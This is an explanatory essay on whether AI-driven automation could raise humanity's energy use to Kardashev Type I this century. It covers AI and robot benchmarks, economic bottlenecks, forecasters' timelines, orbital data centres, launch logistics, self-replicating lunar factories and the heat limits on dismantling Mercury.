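The rapid growth calculated above requires machines to do nearly all the work, which they are far from able to do in late 2026. Most common objections are reasons to expect a delay. By the earlier estimates, an automated economy would take roughly 22 to 31 years to reach Type I power, so full automation could come as late as about 2070 and still leave enough time before 2100. The more serious possibilities are that machines never learn some essential tasks, that governments refuse to allow the expansion, or that nobody has a use for so much energy.

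### What AI and robots can do in 2026

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects from start to finish. It contains 240 projects, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, along with the work that human professionals delivered. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the human's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

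In October 2025 the best AI succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 41.3%, according to the company's own product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

That is very fast progress, though the best AI still fails on more than half the projects. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded physical labour from the index, along with projects that involve dealing with other people and work whose results take time to judge. An AI could therefore score 100% and still be unable to run a steelworks.

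Robots are further behind. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). At that rate, the number doubles every eight years. The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but from a tiny base, and estimates of the total vary.

| Who counted | Humanoid robots shipped, January to June 2026 |
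|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance | More than 30,000, from Chinese companies alone |
| The head of another Chinese industry body | More than 40,000, from China alone |

Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports the IDC count, which was 432% higher than a year before. The highest figure comes from 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026), and the other three come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The counts may differ partly because people disagree about what a humanoid is. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, excludes robots on wheels from its total to date of about 18,000 (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026).

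Forecasters have underestimated the growth in humanoid robot shipments. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). If shipments grew fivefold every year from 50,000 in 2026, they would pass 20 million in 2030. Growth that fast rarely lasts, and it would require customers who find the robots useful.

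It isn't clear that many humanoid robots do useful factory work yet. Humanoids sorted smartphones on a conveyor belt at a Beijing trade show in August, and 廖 reports that manufacturers are trying them on factory lines. According to a Robot Report article on the IFR's view of the industry, humanoids must match human dexterity and productivity before they can fill gaps in the workforce. But the AI that controls robots is improving. On RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%. Anthropic ran the test itself, and a simulation leaves out much of the dirt, wear and clutter of a real factory.

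AI may acquire physical skills late. In a podcast, Erdil and Barnett, then both researchers at Epoch AI, discuss an argument for this associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Evolution has spent a very long time improving the way people see and handle objects, so nearly everyone is good at it and there is little room for a machine to do better. Chess, by contrast, is recent, and people's ability at it varies enormously. Barnett suggests assembling flat-pack furniture as a test of ordinary dexterity, because most people can do it but it takes more than repeating a fixed movement.

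### Tasks that stay human

Binder argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks would limit growth less than people think. Suppose machines take over 19 out of every 20 tasks, measured in working hours, and all the workers move to the remaining one. Twenty times as many people will then be doing it, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of labour. Binder expects that by then someone would probably have automated the remaining task too.

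More generally, if people must do a share f of the work, output can grow by a factor of 1/f. Automating 41% of all work would allow output to grow only 1.7-fold. Even if output grew 20-fold and energy use rose in proportion, it would reach only 400 TW, or 4% of Type I. To reach Type I, people's share of the work would have to fall to 1/500.

The arithmetic also assumes that anyone can do the remaining task. If the task took years of training, and only a tenth of the displaced workers could learn it, the share of the workforce doing it would rise from 5% to 14.5%. Output could then rise to at most 2.9 times its original level.

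Economists call tasks like this weak links. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed them in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), using a standard formula for combining many tasks into one total:

Y = [average of xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, xᵢ is the amount of task i done, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is close to zero, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels. The table shows how much output could grow if machines did 95% of tasks in unlimited amounts.

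| Ease of substitution (σ) | Workers can't change tasks | All workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | No growth | 20-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Binder's example assumes no substitution, which is pessimistic, and perfectly flexible workers, which is optimistic. Nobody knows what σ would be in an economy so unlike today's.

The same approach helps explain why two centuries of automation haven't made growth accelerate. If people automate a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, the economy grows at a steady rate. With fixed proportions, output doubles each time the share of work done by humans halves, so that share would have to halve every year for output to double every year. The limit disappears only when humans do none of the work. In some versions of the model, if machines do all the research as well, growth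 accelerates until output becomes infinite.

Tasks that AI cannot do could limit industrial growth only if production depends on them. A society could keep human judges, nurses and singers and still double its output of steel every year. But production does depend on tasks like repairing a blast furnace or correcting a fault in a chip factory, and nobody has shown that AI can do all of them.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

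The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would add only about 1% to American GDP over ten years. He began with the roughly 20% of work that AI could affect and assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within a decade, or 4.6% of all work. Experiments with AI assistants suggested that they would cut labour costs by 27%, lowering the total cost of the tasks by about 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7%, and extra investment brings the rise in GDP to around 1%.

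Binder objects that this essentially freezes AI's abilities at their 2023 level for ten years. The objection is largely fair, because the savings came from experiments with early chatbots, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index has since risen 16-fold in about a year. But changing the numbers alone doesn't produce explosive growth. If AI did all of the affected work at half the labour cost, the same method would give a productivity gain of about 5%.

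The bigger difference is that the two calculations assume different kinds of economy. Acemoglu's method adds up the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply, which is reasonable when AI is a tool that helps a limited workforce, but it isn't designed for an economy that can manufacture its workers. Binder's calculation starts from that economy, so it can't be used to predict what happens if AI stops advancing when it can do half of all tasks.

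### Slow adoption

Companies can take decades to adopt a technology that already works. An American car factory installed the first industrial robot in 1961. Most countries could buy the same machines as South Korea, which now has 1,066 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, but the International Federation of Robotics puts the world average at 152.

Binder thinks this is a poor guide to AI. Industrial robots were expensive to use because engineers had to program every movement in advance. Taking on an AI worker would be more like hiring a skilled person. Businesses and consumers have already adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. Revenue is another sign of adoption. Erdil expected OpenAI to take in about $12 billion in 2025, roughly triple the year before, and admits to having underestimated how long such growth would last.

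Even Erdil expects fairly fast adoption. In *AI Timelines*, a written discussion from November 2023, he told Habryka that if perfect digital copies of productive people existed, companies would take a few years, perhaps a decade, to make full use of them. Barnett is less sure that fast growth would follow, and gives a 70% to 80% chance that cheap AI as capable as people would raise economic growth above 30% a year.

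A ten-year delay would matter a great deal to anyone living through it, but whether humanity reaches Type I this century depends more on whether full automation comes in 2040 or 2080.

### Permits and public opposition

A new power line in a rich country takes four to eight years to complete, according to the IEA, and permits and disputes with landowners take up much of that time. Robots could build the line faster, but they wouldn't remove local opposition to it.

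How much a delay slows growth depends on when it happens. Waiting for permission to use finished equipment ties up resources that could have been producing more. In the earlier two-industry example, a five-year wait of this kind would cut growth from 0.70 to about 0.20 a year. The economy would then double every three and a half years, so nine doublings would take about 32 years.

Waiting for permission before building ties up very little capital, because companies can apply in advance. But if the economy doubled every year and approval took five years, companies would have to apply for 32 times the economy's present capacity. Officials might well refuse to approve power stations for a society they could hardly imagine.

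Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment but doubts that it could stop deployment everywhere. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in another, and rivalry between countries would create similar pressure. This argument is good for the first few doublings, when an automated economy could fit into a few willing places. It is weaker for a petawatt of solar power, which would take about a sixth of the world's land. People who tolerated a solar farm in a distant desert might object to one that covered their own region.

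Participants in the 2023 discussion differed on how much this matters. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, assumed that governments and companies would slow AI by no more than about a year, though he hoped for a delay of several years. Erdil thought there was a real but less than even chance that regulation, caution and similar factors would keep the acceleration in economic growth below tenfold.

### Would anyone want so much?

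Machines are worth building only if someone wants what they produce. Solar panel factories, for example, can already make more panels than people buy.

Binder replies that there is plenty of unmet demand. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting large custom-built houses or personal care around the clock. This is a strong argument that demand could support a tenfold expansion, but reaching Type I would require a 500-fold increase in energy use. That would give each of 8.3 billion people about 1.2 million watts, 140 times what the average American uses now.

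People are unlikely to use that much energy in their homes and cars, so most of the demand would have to come from somewhere else, such as computing, weapons, space travel, or machines that make more machines. Growth for its own sake can continue for a while if owners expect to benefit later, but eventually someone has to want what it produces, and physics and production tables can't show whether anyone will.

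### Research that has to wait

AI could speed up the thinking in a research project much more than the experiments. If experiments take half the time and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. Instant thinking would double the speed. Researchers could run many experiments at once, and better thinking might reduce the number they need. But some tests have to happen in order, and some are slow, such as leaving a solar panel outdoors for a year, which is the surest way to find out whether it lasts that long.

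This doesn't affect Binder's main estimate, which assumes no new technology. It matters more for the solar system that doubles every 16 days and for faster nanotechnology. That solar system depends on several things nobody has yet made to work.

Epoch AI argues that many forecasters have asked how capable AI might become, but few have worked out how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes defining one technology precisely, making explicit assumptions about the number and ability of the AI workers, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. GDP forecasts can't replace such estimates, because an economy a hundred times larger might or might not have invented a given machine.

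One objection is that people can't predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI replies that people can start by considering what a billion AIs, each matching the best human experts, could do. If that workforce could develop a technology in a few years, a more intelligent one could too. Otherwise, people would at least know what they disagreed about.

Erdil and Barnett argue that even if scientific progress depends on mathematics, it also depends on many other things, so automating mathematics alone wouldn't transform production across the economy. In an interview with Patel, Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company with Erdil to automate work, compares talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines helped make the Industrial Revolution possible, but so did new methods in farming, transport, law and finance.

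### Can AI get enough power for itself?

AI companies have money, urgent demand and political support, so their search for electricity is a useful test of how quickly today's economy can build power supplies. In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centres worldwide used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, about 1.5% of all electricity, and its central projection for 2030 was 945 TWh. Steady growth between those figures would mean about 480 TWh in 2025 and 550 TWh in 2026, when the average power draw would be 63 GW.

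Projections of data centres' electricity use vary widely. The IEA's scenarios for 2035 ranged from about 700 to 1,700 TWh. In 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, projected that American data centres would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, up from 176 TWh in 2023.

The central projection is that data centres' electricity use will grow by about 15% a year, doubling every five years. That is much faster than the growth of total energy use, but far slower than an economy that doubles every year. If data centres somehow kept up this growth until 2100, they would use between one and two petawatts.

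Power often takes longer to arrange than the building that needs it. The table gives typical waits from around 2025.

| What companies wait for | Typical wait | What automation could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| A new data centre | 2 to 3 years | Construction and equipment |
| A large transformer | 2 to 3 years | Winding, steelmaking and building new factories |
| A connection for a new American power plant | About 5 years from request to operation | Technical studies and building work |
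| A large gas turbine | 5 years or more for some new orders | Casting, machining and building new factories |
| A new power line in a rich country | 4 to 8 years | Surveys, design and building work |

The IEA thought these problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centres. Some companies avoid the grid altogether. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got a large data centre in Memphis running in 122 days, partly by bringing in mobile gas turbines. Local residents objected to the pollution.

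Automation would help most with transformers and turbines. Their makers are short of skilled workers and factory space, and robots could do the work and build the factories. But turbine makers remember the early 2000s, when they expanded for a boom that collapsed. Cheap labour would make expansion less risky, but future orders would still be uncertain. Grid connections and power lines would still be slow to build wherever the delay came from disputes over who should pay, whose land to cross or whether to build at all.

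The waits of the mid-2020s arose because one industry's demand suddenly outgrew suppliers that had planned for slow growth, so they don't set a fixed limit on how fast growth can happen. Electricity supply is a similar bottleneck in Binder's model of the transition.

### When will energy use rise a thousandfold?

In the 2023 discussion, Habryka asked three forecasters when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as humanity did then. That would be about 20 PW, twice the Type I level. Kokotajlo's median date was 2031, and Erdil's was 2177.

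They also disagreed about how soon AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was four years, and Erdil's was 40. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave 13.

Kokotajlo expected companies to reach this level mainly by spending more on computing and improving existing language models, with AI engineers then speeding up the research. Cotra broadly agreed but thought it would take longer, because AI was still poor at learning from a few examples and useful products had arrived later than expected. Erdil thought there was only a 50% chance that this way of forecasting captured what mattered, and he distrusted any chain of reasoning that led to such an extreme conclusion.

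Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed partly about how to allow for delays. Kokotajlo would add about three years to a forecast, because he thought people underestimate the steps in a plan but not a trend they can measure. Erdil would multiply the whole forecast. The two methods give similar answers for a four-year forecast but can differ by decades for a 20-year one.

Kokotajlo's date requires very fast growth. In January 2025 he said he expected AGI in about 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and a self-replicating robot economy within about three more years. Ten doublings in three years would mean one about every three and a half months, which is faster than Binder's maximum for methods that companies have already used. Growth that fast would need new technology, and nearly all the new energy use would have to be in space, or behind very large sunshades, to avoid overheating the Earth.

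Erdil's date would also require a departure from business as usual. To reach a thousandfold increase by 2177, growth would have to average 4.6% a year for a century and a half, slightly more than in the 1950s.

By 2025 Erdil's estimate had fallen from 40 years to about 30, closer to the others', mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than expected. In the later interview with Patel, Erdil gave 2045 as the date when AI could do everything people can do remotely, and Besiroglu gave a date about five years earlier. They argued that AI had gained roughly one major ability every three years and still lacked several, such as carrying out long plans. They added that huge increases in computing had helped produce those gains and would be hard to repeat.

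Some of their examples have dated quickly. Erdil said that AI systems couldn't book a flight properly, though he expected that to change within the year. Fable 5.2 now scores 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, which tests how well AI systems use ordinary computer programs. That score supports forecasts that AI will be able to do office work sooner, but it is much weaker evidence about factories.

Cotra's forecast has also become much shorter, because AI improved on tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. Kokotajlo's forecast moved later, then partly back. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project reported slightly shorter forecasts again in its next update. Replacing those engineers is a narrower achievement than doing 99% of remote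 jobs, which Kokotajlo had once expected AI to do by 2027.

Energy statistics can't yet settle the dispute. When someone offered Kokotajlo a bet on the world's energy use in 2027, he replied that they probably both expected the same number. He expected energy use to stay close to its old trend until robots began to multiply, and then to rise too quickly for annual figures to give much warning. The number of robots doing useful work and the share of factory tasks they can do without help would be better early signs.

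Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how long the growth in energy would take once AI could do remote jobs. In 2023 Kokotajlo's median date for the thousandfold rise came four years after his median date for such AI, while Erdil's came 114 years after. Subtracting one median from another gives only a rough idea of the delay each expected, but the difference is too large to come from their views on AI progress alone. Erdil could accept Kokotajlo's date for AI and still expect the rise in energy to take generations.

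## Could energy capture move into space this century?

Some energy capture will probably move into space this century. Companies plan to run computers on solar power in orbit from 2027 or 2028, and rockets launched from Earth could eventually support tens of terawatts of solar power there. Reaching petawatts would take factories on the Moon or asteroids that make most of their own equipment, and nobody has built such a factory.

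A civilisation well beyond Type I would have to use most of its energy away from the Earth. Solar panels covering all the land would yield about 6 PW, and releasing 10 PW of heat from fuels would warm the planet by about 16 °C. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly two billion times what the Earth intercepts.

### What space offers

Sunlight in orbit carries 1,361 W/m², compared with an average of about 200 W/m² at a sunny site on the ground. A satellite can stay in sunlight nearly all the time in a "dawn-dusk" orbit, which follows the line between day and night and turns once a year to keep facing the Sun. In the Google study *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) say that a panel in such an orbit receives up to eight times as much energy a year as one at mid-latitude on Earth. At 25% efficiency,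 the orbiting panel would deliver about 340 W/m² almost continuously, so it would not need batteries to supply power overnight.

Earth orbit has plenty of room at first. A terawatt would take about 2,900 square kilometres of panels, slightly more than the area of Luxembourg, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect several terawatts of computing to fit into low dawn-dusk orbits. Type I power would take 29 million square kilometres. That is more than the area of the ring between 500 and 1,000 km up where dawn-dusk satellites could fly, so most of the collectors would have to orbit higher or orbit the Sun.

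The older idea is to send the energy to Earth. Isaac Asimov described space solar power in a 1941 short story, and engineers have since designed satellites that would beam microwaves to receivers on the ground. The beam spreads as it travels, so a transmitter one kilometre wide in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, would produce a spot about 11 km wide at the usual wavelength of 12 cm. Typical designs lose about half the electricity on the way, which cuts the advantage over a panel on the ground from eight times to about four. The delivered power also adds to the heat on Earth. Computers in orbit avoid these problems because they send back only data.

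### How heat leaves a spacecraft

A vacuum carries no heat away by contact, so a satellite has to radiate it. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

A is the area, T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is the constant introduced earlier, and ε is the emissivity, about 0.9 for a good radiator. The table applies the law to a flat panel that radiates from both faces.

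| Radiator temperature | Heat radiated per m² of panel | Panel area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 27 °C (300 K) | 0.83 kW | 1.2 km² |
| 77 °C (350 K) | 1.5 kW | 0.65 km² |
| 127 °C (400 K) | 2.6 kW | 0.38 km² |

The solar panels for a gigawatt would cover 2.9 km², which is more than the area of the radiator. Infrared radiation from the Earth would warm the radiator slightly in low orbit, and the radiator would have to stay edge-on to the Sun. Physics therefore allows computers in space to be cooled, contrary to what some people say, but pumps, coolant and pipes add mass and can leak.

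A satellite might not need separate radiators. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes putting chips on the panels that collect sunlight. A dark plate that absorbs 90% of the sunlight and radiates from both faces settles at about 58 °C, even if it uses all its electricity on the spot, and chips can work at that temperature.

SpaceX's first design, AI1, has up to 110 square metres of radiator, according to TechSpot. SpaceX's product page, *Starmind*, gives an average computing load of 120 kW and a peak of 150 kW. If both sides of the radiator faced only empty sky, it would run at about 48 °C at the average load and 67 °C at the peak, which is reasonable. Musk later raised the peak to 250 kW, according to *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite*, a post on Basenor's company blog. At that load the same radiator would reach about 113 °C, too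 hot for ordinary chips, so the upgraded satellite probably needs a bigger one.

### Data centres in orbit

In January 2026, SpaceX applied to the FCC, the American agency that licenses satellite radio links, to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The company described the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (FCC, 2026).

A million satellites averaging 120 kW would be a very small step up the Kardashev scale. They would use 120 GW, or one part in three thousand trillion of the Sun's output, and adding that to humanity's 20 TW would raise K by less than 0.001. The satellites would still use about twice the average power of all the world's data centres in 2026. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) gives a higher total, closer to what a million of the upgraded satellites would use.

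The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. Riley (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*, reports that SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040, or lose the licence. Musk says the first AI1 could reach orbit in the third quarter of 2027. The company's prospectus for its public share sale in June gives a slightly later date for deployment, "as early as 2028" (Fortune, 2026).

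Other companies have smaller plans. Through Project Suncatcher, Google wants to fly clusters of satellites carrying its own AI chips. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart so that lasers can carry enough data between them. In November Google booked a launch on a New Glenn rocket from Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). Blue Origin has applied to launch up to 51,600 data-centre satellites of its own. A start-up called Starcloud raised $250 million in August.

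Engineers have also suggested larger structures. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a long chain of computers and solar panels held together by tethers, with 2 to 20 megawatts of computing power. A thousand SpaceX satellites would provide 120 megawatts, so even the largest version would match the computing power of fewer than 170 of them.

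Very little of this has flown. Small AI programs already run on satellites, where they pick out clouds in images and plan tasks, according to *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026). The Next Web reports that Starcloud launched the first powerful AI chip into space, a single Nvidia H100, in November 2025. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and SpaceX's full constellation would need more than a hundred million times that. Better hardware is on the way, since Nvidia has redesigned its Vera Rubin computing platform for space with SpaceX's help (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

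### How many launches would it take?

A one-terawatt system that produces 100 watts per kilogram would have a mass of 10 billion kilograms, or 10 million tonnes. A rocket that carries 100 tonnes would have to fly 100,000 times to launch it.

SpaceX gives 70 kW per ton (70 W/kg) for AI1, including the mass of the computers. The last column of the table assumes satellites that produce 1,000 W/kg, ten times the 100 W/kg case, and rockets that carry twice as much.

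| Power in orbit | 70 W/kg, 100 t per flight | 100 W/kg, 100 t per flight | 1,000 W/kg, 200 t per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | 14,000 flights | 10,000 flights | 500 flights |
| 1 TW | 140,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 20 TW (humanity's use) | 2.9 million | 2 million | 100,000 |
| 10 PW (Type I) | 1.4 billion | 1 billion | 50 million |

SpaceX put 2,213 tonnes into orbit in 2025, up from 1,210 in 2023, according to *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*, a summary of the prospectus. Fortune reports that the company has launched over 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023. Launching 10 million tonnes would take about 4,500 years at the 2025 rate. If the rate kept growing by 35% a year, as it did between 2023 and 2025, SpaceX would reach that total by about 2049.

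This depends on Starship, a new rocket that the company designed to be fully reusable. *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time* (Jewett, 2026) reports that SpaceX first caught a Starship returning from an orbital flight on 14 November 2026. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who keeps a catalogue of launches, told Scientific American that SpaceX would make the rocket work, but not as quickly as some of its fans think.

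SpaceX aims to add 100 GW of orbital computing every year, which it says in its prospectus "will require thousands of launches per year". *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) counts only about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. At 100 tonnes per launch and 70 W/kg, those would add 1 GW a year, 1% of the goal. Canales, who once worked at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's licence, concludes that SpaceX will build a pilot fleet at most. That is a fair reading of the present permits, but regulators can approve more launches, and the first flights with useful cargo will be better evidence of the real limit.

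The energy needed for launch isn't an obstacle. Each Starship flight burns a little over 1,000 tonnes of methane, which releases about 565 MJ for every kilogram of a 100-tonne payload. A satellite that produces 100 W/kg would generate that much energy in about two months. A thousand rockets each flying once a day would use about 3% of the world's present energy supply and could add 3.7 TW of satellite capacity a year. If the satellites lasted five years, total capacity would level off at about 18 TW.

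### Cost, repair and collisions

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues find that SpaceX's launch price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass launched has doubled. If that continues, the price would fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035, though reaching it would take about 180 Starship launches a year. At that price, launching satellites built like SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of their life. American data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of power.

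This comparison leaves out the cost of the satellites themselves. In all four independent cost models that Canales reviewed, computing costs more in orbit than on Earth, from about 1.5 times as much to more than 3 times. SpaceX warns investors in its own prospectus that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", Reuters reports.

Even free power would also usually save much less over five years than the price of a chip. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 to $40,000. Five years of electricity for it costs between $2,000 and $10,500 at the prices above. Launch costs per chip would fall from about $74,000 on today's Falcon 9 to $1,600 if Starship reached its target of $100 per kilogram.

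A better argument for going to orbit is speed. SpaceX says satellites are the fastest way to expand because electricity has become so hard to find on Earth. Companies wait years for grid connections and power lines, which satellites don't need. Satellites do need launch permits, though, and companies could also avoid the grid by building solar farms and batteries in a desert.

Technicians can't visit a satellite to replace broken parts, and radiation causes additional faults. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google tested one of the company's AI chips in a proton beam. Its memory began to malfunction at nearly three times the dose expected over five years in orbit, while the rest of the chip kept working at 20 times the expected dose. Stray particles would corrupt about one answer in three million. The researchers think this error rate is probably acceptable for answering users' questions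 but don't yet know whether it is for training new models, where one undetected error can spread.

Satellites' short lifetimes matter more in larger fleets. A terawatt fleet at 100 W/kg that lasted five years would need 20,000 launches a year, or 55 a day, just for replacements. SpaceX's million satellites would weigh about 2.1 million tonnes. If they also lasted five years, more than 1,000 tonnes of old satellites would burn up in the atmosphere every day, many times the mass of natural meteor dust. The American Astronomical Society has raised concerns about this pollution, collisions and the effect on the night sky (Grossman, 2026, *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites*).

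Adding a million satellites to Starlink's roughly 11,000 would cause about 8,000 times as many collisions if they all moved at random in the same space and nobody steered them, because collisions would then rise with the square of the number of satellites. The real increase would be far smaller, since operators steer their satellites and the new ones would fly at many altitudes. But failed satellites can't be steered. Air drag removes them from 500 km within years, whereas at 1,000 km they can stay up for centuries. Riley reports that the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km, and four of the six planned altitude bands are above that. SpaceX has to submit a final plan before using them.

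### Factories on the Moon and asteroids

Launching a Type I system from Earth would take about a billion flights if its satellites produced 100 W/kg. The rockets' fuel would release as much energy as humanity now uses in about 90 years. A thousand rockets, each flying once a day, would need 2,700 years to launch it all. If the satellites were ten times lighter and the rockets twice as large, it would still take 137 years, even if nothing had to be replaced in that time.

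The Moon is much easier to launch from than the Earth. Escaping its gravity takes 2.8 MJ per kilogram, compared with 63 MJ for the Earth's. The Moon also has no air, so an electromagnetic catapult called a mass driver could throw material straight off the surface. At 50% efficiency, that would take about a hundredth of the energy in the fuel a Starship burns to put the same mass into low Earth orbit. Lunar rock contains silicon, aluminium, iron and oxygen, which are most of what a silicon solar panel needs. It has very little carbon or hydrogen, so Binder's lightweight plastic panels would be a poor choice there. Some asteroids are rich in both, and their gravity is far weaker, but sunlight in the main belt is only about a seventh as strong as near the Earth.

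A factory that could copy itself would make most of the launches unnecessary. If rockets delivered 1,000 tonnes of self-copying equipment to the Moon, it would take about 27 doublings to reach 100 billion tonnes, the mass of a Type I system at 100 W/kg. That would take 27 years at one doubling a year, or 53 years at one every two years. Landing the first 1,000 tonnes might take about 150 launches, since Scientific American reports that each lunar mission would require SpaceX to refuel a ship in orbit 14 times.

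The factory would have to make nearly everything itself. If one part in a thousand still came from Earth, a Type I system would need a million flights to carry those parts. Chips are the most likely import because they are light and very hard to make.

In 1980, NASA produced a design for a self-replicating lunar factory, and Robert Freitas designed a 500-tonne probe that could copy itself. Each copy of the probe would take 500 years, mostly because it would gather fusion fuel slowly. A solar-powered factory wouldn't have that delay. Neither design has been built, and SpaceX describes its own lunar plans as being at an early stage and reliant on unproven technology.

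### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation might build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star. They wanted to show that humanity could send probes to every galaxy within reach, using the energy the Sun puts out in about six hours. They proposed dismantling Mercury to make the collectors, as it is close to the Sun, rich in metal and airless.

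The plan is a feedback loop. Solar panels power machines that mine Mercury and throw the material into space, where other machines turn it into collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

- The first power source is one square kilometre of panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that collectors intercept reaches Mercury as useful energy.
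- A tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, at about 9 MJ per kilogram. The rest goes into processing rock or is lost.
- Material takes five years to become a working collector in the right orbit.
- Half of Mercury's mass is usable.

Half of Mercury's mass is 1.65 × 10²³ kilograms. Spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, it would come to 3.92 kg/m², the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

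The loop runs so fast because a collector takes only 2.7 days to supply the energy to lift its own replacement. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 W/m², so each square metre of collector sends back 3,000 W, of which 300 W goes into lifting. Building another square metre requires lifting 7.84 kg of rock, half of it waste, which takes 71 MJ. After the energy is supplied, there is a five-year wait. With the 2.7 days as T and the five years as τ, the formula used earlier for solar panels, g × T × e^(gτ) = 1, gives a growth rate of 0.98 a year, or a doubling time of about eight and a half months. At that pace Mercury would be gone in about 36 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's model gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

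Armstrong and Sandberg say that the details matter little as long as the loop works. That is true of the energy figures, since halving the collectors' efficiency would slow growth by only about 11%. The five-year wait for refining, manufacturing and delivery matters more, because stretching it to ten years would lengthen the doubling time to 15 months. It also has the least engineering behind it, since the machines that would do this work don't exist. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can automate any task and copy anything found in nature, and they expect self-replicating machines to be available "over the next few millennia". They do think that a major government could already set up a small mine on Mercury and a factory in orbit to turn the rock into collectors, though at great cost. Their 31-year schedule is for a fully automated version.

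### Why Mercury would overheat

The weakest step in the plan is getting rid of waste heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law to calculate that Mercury's surface would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate away the Sun's entire output as heat. The post generously assumes that half of the energy lifts material and half becomes heat. The table shows, for each surface temperature, how long it would then take to supply the 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules needed to pull Mercury apart.

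| Surface temperature | What happens at about this temperature | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Most rock stays solid | 14,000 years |
| 2,000 K | Rock and iron melt | 850 years |
| 3,000 K | Rock and iron boil | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant materials melt | 53 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the energy goes into the lifting, which would make these times up to nine times longer. Their 31-year schedule therefore can't work as described.

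The post considers several remedies, including deliberately vaporising Mercury by aiming mirrors at it. But focused sunlight can't heat anything above the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 K. Beamed microwaves could exceed that temperature with a powerful enough transmitter. Storing the heat inside Mercury would melt the whole planet within hours at full power.

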